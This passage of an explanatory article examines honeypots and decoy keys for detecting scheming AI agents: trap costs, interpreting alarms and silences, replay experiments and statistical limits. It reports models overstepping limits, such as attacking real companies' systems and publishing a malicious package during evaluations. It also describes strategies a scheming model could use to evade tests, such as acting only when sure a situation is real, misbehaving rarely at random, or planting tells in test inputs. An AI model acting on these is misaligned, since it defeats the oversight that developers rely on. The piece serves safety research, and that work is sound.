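| Total cost | $84,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost per usable run, C | $280 | $100 |

Some of these inputs are close to published figures. Recent Claude models voiced suspicion in 43% to 67% of Siren's scenarios, around the 0.5 used for the real trap. In Tracebit's October study, the average model bill for a run by OpenAI's Astra was $5.55 with ordinary decoys and $21.77 with all nine added traps. Those figures exclude AWS infrastructure, so a total of $40 for a run on real machines is reasonable.

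The simulation is much cheaper in this example, even though agents suspect it in four runs out of five. A simulated run costs $20 on average, so the cost per usable run reaches the real trap's $280 only when 1 − s falls to 20/280, or about 0.07. The real trap is cheaper only if agents voice suspicion in more than about 93% of simulated runs.

More runs would lower the real trap's cost per usable run, but not enough to make it cheaper than the simulation. As n grows, the building cost per run approaches zero, and the cost per usable run approaches $80 for the real trap and $50 for the simulation. Even then, the simulation would cost more only if more than 87.5% of its runs were discarded.

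Upkeep belongs in F. If the real trap needs $2,000 of work a month for a year, F rises to $84,000 and the cost per usable run to $360. Neglecting the trap raises s instead. If the owner skips the upkeep and the stale trap arouses suspicion in 75% of runs, each usable run costs $560. A new model that is better at spotting tests can also raise s, even if the trap is well maintained.

The formula counts every run without voiced suspicion as usable, even if the agent silently suspected a test. Suppose agents silently suspect a test in 20% of the runs that the developer keeps from the real trap and in 75% of those from the simulation. A run without any suspicion would then cost $350 with the real trap and $400 with the simulation, making the real trap cheaper. The developer could not determine those two percentages from the transcripts.

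## What do an alarm and a silence prove?

Security teams expect almost no false alarms from decoys because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one. *Honeypots for AI Agents* makes an exception for shared workstations, where a developer may come across a planted credential and use it for real work.

This reasoning shows only whether something used a credential that its task didn't call for. That is enough for an owner deciding whether to cancel a key. A developer who suspects scheming also needs to know why the agent used the credential, and an agent can have more innocent reasons than a human intruder. Agents search widely, so they find decoys that an employee would never see. They also try whatever might finish the task, and they may think they are allowed to. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website partly because it could reach the site from the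 exercise network. When Anthropic replayed the run and asked the model whether it had authorisation, 75% of its answers were yes.

Alarms with an innocent cause are still useful because they show which files and accounts agents try to use in ordinary work, so the owner can narrow the agents' access.

### Why did the agent use the decoy?

Once the owner has ruled out a person or an ordinary program, four explanations for the alarm remain. The agent may have misread its permissions. It may have known it was going too far but put the task first. It may have followed instructions that an attacker planted, or it may have a covert goal. Each tends to leave different traces.

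| Explanation | What the log would probably show | What to change in a repeat run |
|---|---|---|
| Misread permission | The agent uses the key openly and mentions it in its report | State that the key is off limits |
| Excess zeal | The agent tries the key after other methods fail | Let the agent give up without penalty |
| Planted instructions | The agent reads an outside document, then starts looking for keys | Remove the document |
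| Covert goal | The agent uses the key for something unrelated to the task, or hides that it did | Make the key useless for the task |

Each of the first three changes should sharply reduce use of the key if the matching explanation is right. With the last change, continued use would support the explanation, because an agent that still takes a key it doesn't need probably wants it for something else.

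A ban is the least conclusive of these changes. It will stop an agent that misread its permissions, but it may also stop a scheming agent that is afraid of getting caught. A trip after a ban is more informative, though less so if the agent read the ban long before, because it may have stopped taking the ban into account. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope into replays of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

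The order of events in the log can also help explain an agent's behavior. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it looked elsewhere. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to abandon it failed, and the model tried to give up seven more times during a run in which it also broke into someone else's machine. This looks much more like pressure to finish than a hidden plan to gain access. Across the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

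A model's written reasoning is harder to use. Anthropic's July account of the incidents relied on it heavily. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds that current AIs often adopt beliefs that rationalise their behaviour. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

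Two of Anthropic's experiments show why. In the first, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's commands, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model's reasoning during the run itself had clearly treated about 1% as signs of the real internet. In the second, Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked the model about possible harm. The model acknowledged it in 13% of answers when asked normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

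Specific follow-up questions can still be useful. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

### Repeating the run with one change

The most informative method is to replay the run from just before the alarm went off and change one thing. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 at the point where it had found the real company.

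| Change to the replay | Replays in which the model acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none because the model already had that information. With the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was read-only. The best explanation is therefore that the model misread what it was permitted to do, although Anthropic also calls it reckless for never checking.

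An unreleased research model had attacked neighbouring machines on the network after the test environment shut down its target. To test whether excess zeal was the cause, Anthropic ran another replay in which the instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

A developer could use the same method on a decoy key. Suppose an agent uses the key while fixing a failing test, then uses it again in 40 of 100 unchanged replays. If the count falls to 2 in 100 replays with one paragraph deleted from the README, that paragraph is the likely cause, and the developer should find out who wrote it.

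Replays have weaknesses too. The model starts from a record of its own earlier actions, so it may continue a pattern it wouldn't have started otherwise. In the longer replays, another model also had to make up the results of commands. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking seems doubtful for decoys, because an agent with a covert goal has a reason to write misleading reasoning but would find it much harder to mislead consistently across hundreds of altered replays.

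### How many alarms point to a covert goal?

Even a good trap can produce mostly innocent alarms if covert goals are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer runs an agent 10,000 times and the agent has a covert goal in 10 of those runs. The trap catches 6 of the 10. In the other 9,990 runs, the agent sets off the trap 0.5% of the time, either for innocent reasons or because of planted instructions.

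| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert goal | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No covert goal | 50 | 9,940 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 56 | 9,944 | 10,000 |

Only 6 of the 56 alarms, about 11%, involve a covert goal. An alarm is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance of a covert goal from 0.1% to 11%. It justifies an investigation, but a developer who announced after each alarm that the agent was scheming would be wrong about nine times in ten.

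The result depends heavily on how common covert goals are, which nobody knows. If only one run in 10,000 involved a covert goal, about 1% of alarms would come from those runs.

Reducing innocent trips helps more than building a better trap. Even if the trap caught all 10 covert runs, the share of alarms that come from covert runs would rise only to about 17%. A clear rule against using stray keys might instead cut the 50 other trips to 5, a 90% reduction, which is within the range that Siren's rules achieved for reaching outside the sandbox. If the trap still caught 6 covert runs, they would account for 55% of alarms. The rule might also make scheming agents more careful. If the trap then caught only 3 covert runs, the share would be 38%.

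Developers also need to consider how they found the behaviour. Anthropic, which often searches for scenarios in which its models fail, advises asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. It also warns against comparing models by such failures, because researchers may have tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with. A newer model may look better only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that makes it fail.

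### What a silent trap rules out

Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. It also gives the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

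If an agent never trips a decoy in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true trip rate is about 1% per run. An agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of tripping no decoys in 300 runs, and an agent with a higher rate would have a smaller chance.

A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for an agent that runs often, since it allows up to 100 trips in 10,000 runs. In the invented example above, a covert agent trips the decoy in 6 of 10,000 runs. A test of 300 runs would miss this behaviour about five times in six.

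The limit is also too low if the agent sometimes recognises the trap. Suppose it always holds back when it does, and let *r* be the share of runs in which this happens. Only the other runs provide any evidence, so the upper limit on how often it takes bait it hasn't recognised becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

| Share of runs in which the agent recognises the trap | Runs that provide evidence, out of 300 | Upper limit |
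|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 67% | 99 | 3% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

In the last row, the agent could take every real key it finds and the test would look the same.

Developers can't read *r* directly from the transcripts, because some models recognise bait and take it anyway, and others may recognise it without writing that down. A developer can roughly estimate a trap's sensitivity by giving a model a covert goal and checking whether the trap catches it. If the trap misses this model, its silence means little. If the trap catches it, that is only partial evidence that the trap works, because a model following a planted goal may take less care to hide than one pursuing its own goal.

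Silence is also uninformative when the agent never reaches the bait. If the agent opened the folder with the decoy key in only 200 of the 300 runs, the limit rises to 1.5%, even if it never recognised the trap. The agent's log shows which runs to count.

The 300 runs must also be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. Suppose a developer runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario. The test then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is about 26%. The problem is worse if every scenario contains the same clue that it is a test, because that clue could keep the agent from taking the bait in any of them.

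### Can traps show that a model isn't scheming?

Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that developers should not rely on tests like honeypots to conclude that a model is safe. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is scheming. By behavioural red-teaming, Shlegeris means searching before release for inputs that make a model do something very bad, and honeypots are one way to do this.

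The argument uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times as likely a result is under one hypothesis as under another. Shlegeris supposes that a developer sees a 20% chance that its model is scheming and wants a test that blocks 95% of scheming models but only 10% of honest ones. An honest model would pass 90% of the time and a scheming one 5%, so a pass has a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of honesty, which Shlegeris rounds to 20. After a pass, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1.4%. Shlegeris thinks behavioural tests might realistically give a factor of 2, which would leave the chance at 11%.

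In the invented example, silence in one run is about 2.5 times as likely without a covert goal as with one. If the runs were independent, four silent runs would be enough to reach a factor of 20, since 2.5⁴ is about 39. But a model with a consistent strategy for avoiding traps will avoid them in every run, so its runs are not independent and the ratios can't simply be multiplied.

Shlegeris describes two strategies that a capable model could use. The first is to misbehave only when it is sure the situation is real. It might wait until its context contains a million tokens of convincing work from an AI company, including new research papers and the results of experiments it ran itself. A tester would struggle to fake all of this without giving the model some clue.

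The second strategy is to act rarely and at random, which works even if the model can't distinguish tests from real use. Shlegeris estimates that a developer can test about 0.1% as many inputs as the model will face after release. If the model will face 10 million inputs and misbehaves on one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of catching it, but the model will misbehave about 100 times in use. The strategy fails when the model will have only a few chances to do serious harm, because a model that rarely acts would probably miss them all.

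Misbehavior is hard to interpret because honest models also make strange mistakes. Searching harder may not help, since a determined search can probably make almost any model behave badly. The developer may then be unable to tell whether it has exposed a scheming model or confused an honest one.

Shlegeris is more optimistic about catching a scheming model than about clearing an honest one. The weakest scheming models may be careless and easy to trick. Some may also take several incriminating actions at once, such as exploiting a flaw, lying about it and leaving messages for other copies of themselves. That would be much stronger evidence of scheming than a single attempt to use a stray key.

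### The agents that avoid the trap

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes public traps for AI agents that no one controls. It acknowledges that a superintelligent agent would probably recognise and avoid the traps, or have no need for what they offer, but argues that weaker agents are also dangerous and that an agent that knows traps exist has to use resources looking for them. It suggests traps ranging from obvious to well hidden, so that developers could learn how sophisticated agents have become from which ones go off. This would work for agents that get caught, but silence from the best-hidden traps could mean either that no capable agents exist or that they recognised the traps.

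The deterrent effect could be large. Suppose an agent would lose 99 times as much from getting caught as it would gain from a key. If it weighs these outcomes by their probabilities, stealing the key isn't worthwhile when the chance that it is bait is above 1%. But an agent that leaves keys alone for this reason still has its covert goal, and its record looks the same as an honest agent's, so the better a trap deters theft, the less we can infer from its silence about what the agent wants.

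Readers of the post disagreed about whether to discuss honeypots in public, since the discussion may end up in a future model's training data. As a compromise, one suggested that the owner publish whether anything has accessed a trap but keep its location and design secret. An agent would then know that traps exist without knowing which keys to avoid.

Tom Davidson, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, is more hopeful that evidence of scheming will appear if scheming exists. If weak scheming models behave well to avoid detection, Davidson argues, developers can have them design better tests for the next generation. A later model would have to be much smarter to defeat, on its first attempt, a test that an earlier one had spent a long time designing. This argument assumes that the earlier model would do the work honestly. Shlegeris thinks a scheming model asked to write test inputs might deliberately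 include tells, which could force developers to use other and possibly weaker models.

Live decoys avoid some of these difficulties. Shlegeris notes that continuing to test during deployment reduces the problem of inventing realistic inputs. A live decoy also sits among real work, so waiting for a realistic context doesn't protect the agent. Stealing rarely doesn't protect it much either. If half of the tempting keys within its reach are decoys and it can't tell which, it has a 50% chance of getting away with one theft but only about a 3% chance of getting away with five. Decoys are little help, though, if the first theft is enough to cause a disaster. Shlegeris recommends that a rushed but reasonable developer put three times as much effort into other control measures, which limit the harm a scheming model can do, as into behavioural red-teaming.

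Traps also produce evidence that outsiders can examine. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internal activity are unlikely to persuade others that it is misaligned if the model hasn't done anything wrong. A log of an agent stealing a key and lying about it is easier to understand. Shlegeris warns that researchers have many opportunities to steer such results towards the conclusion they want, so outsiders would still need to know how many scenarios the developer tried and how it chose which results to report. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to records from outside the period of the incidents.
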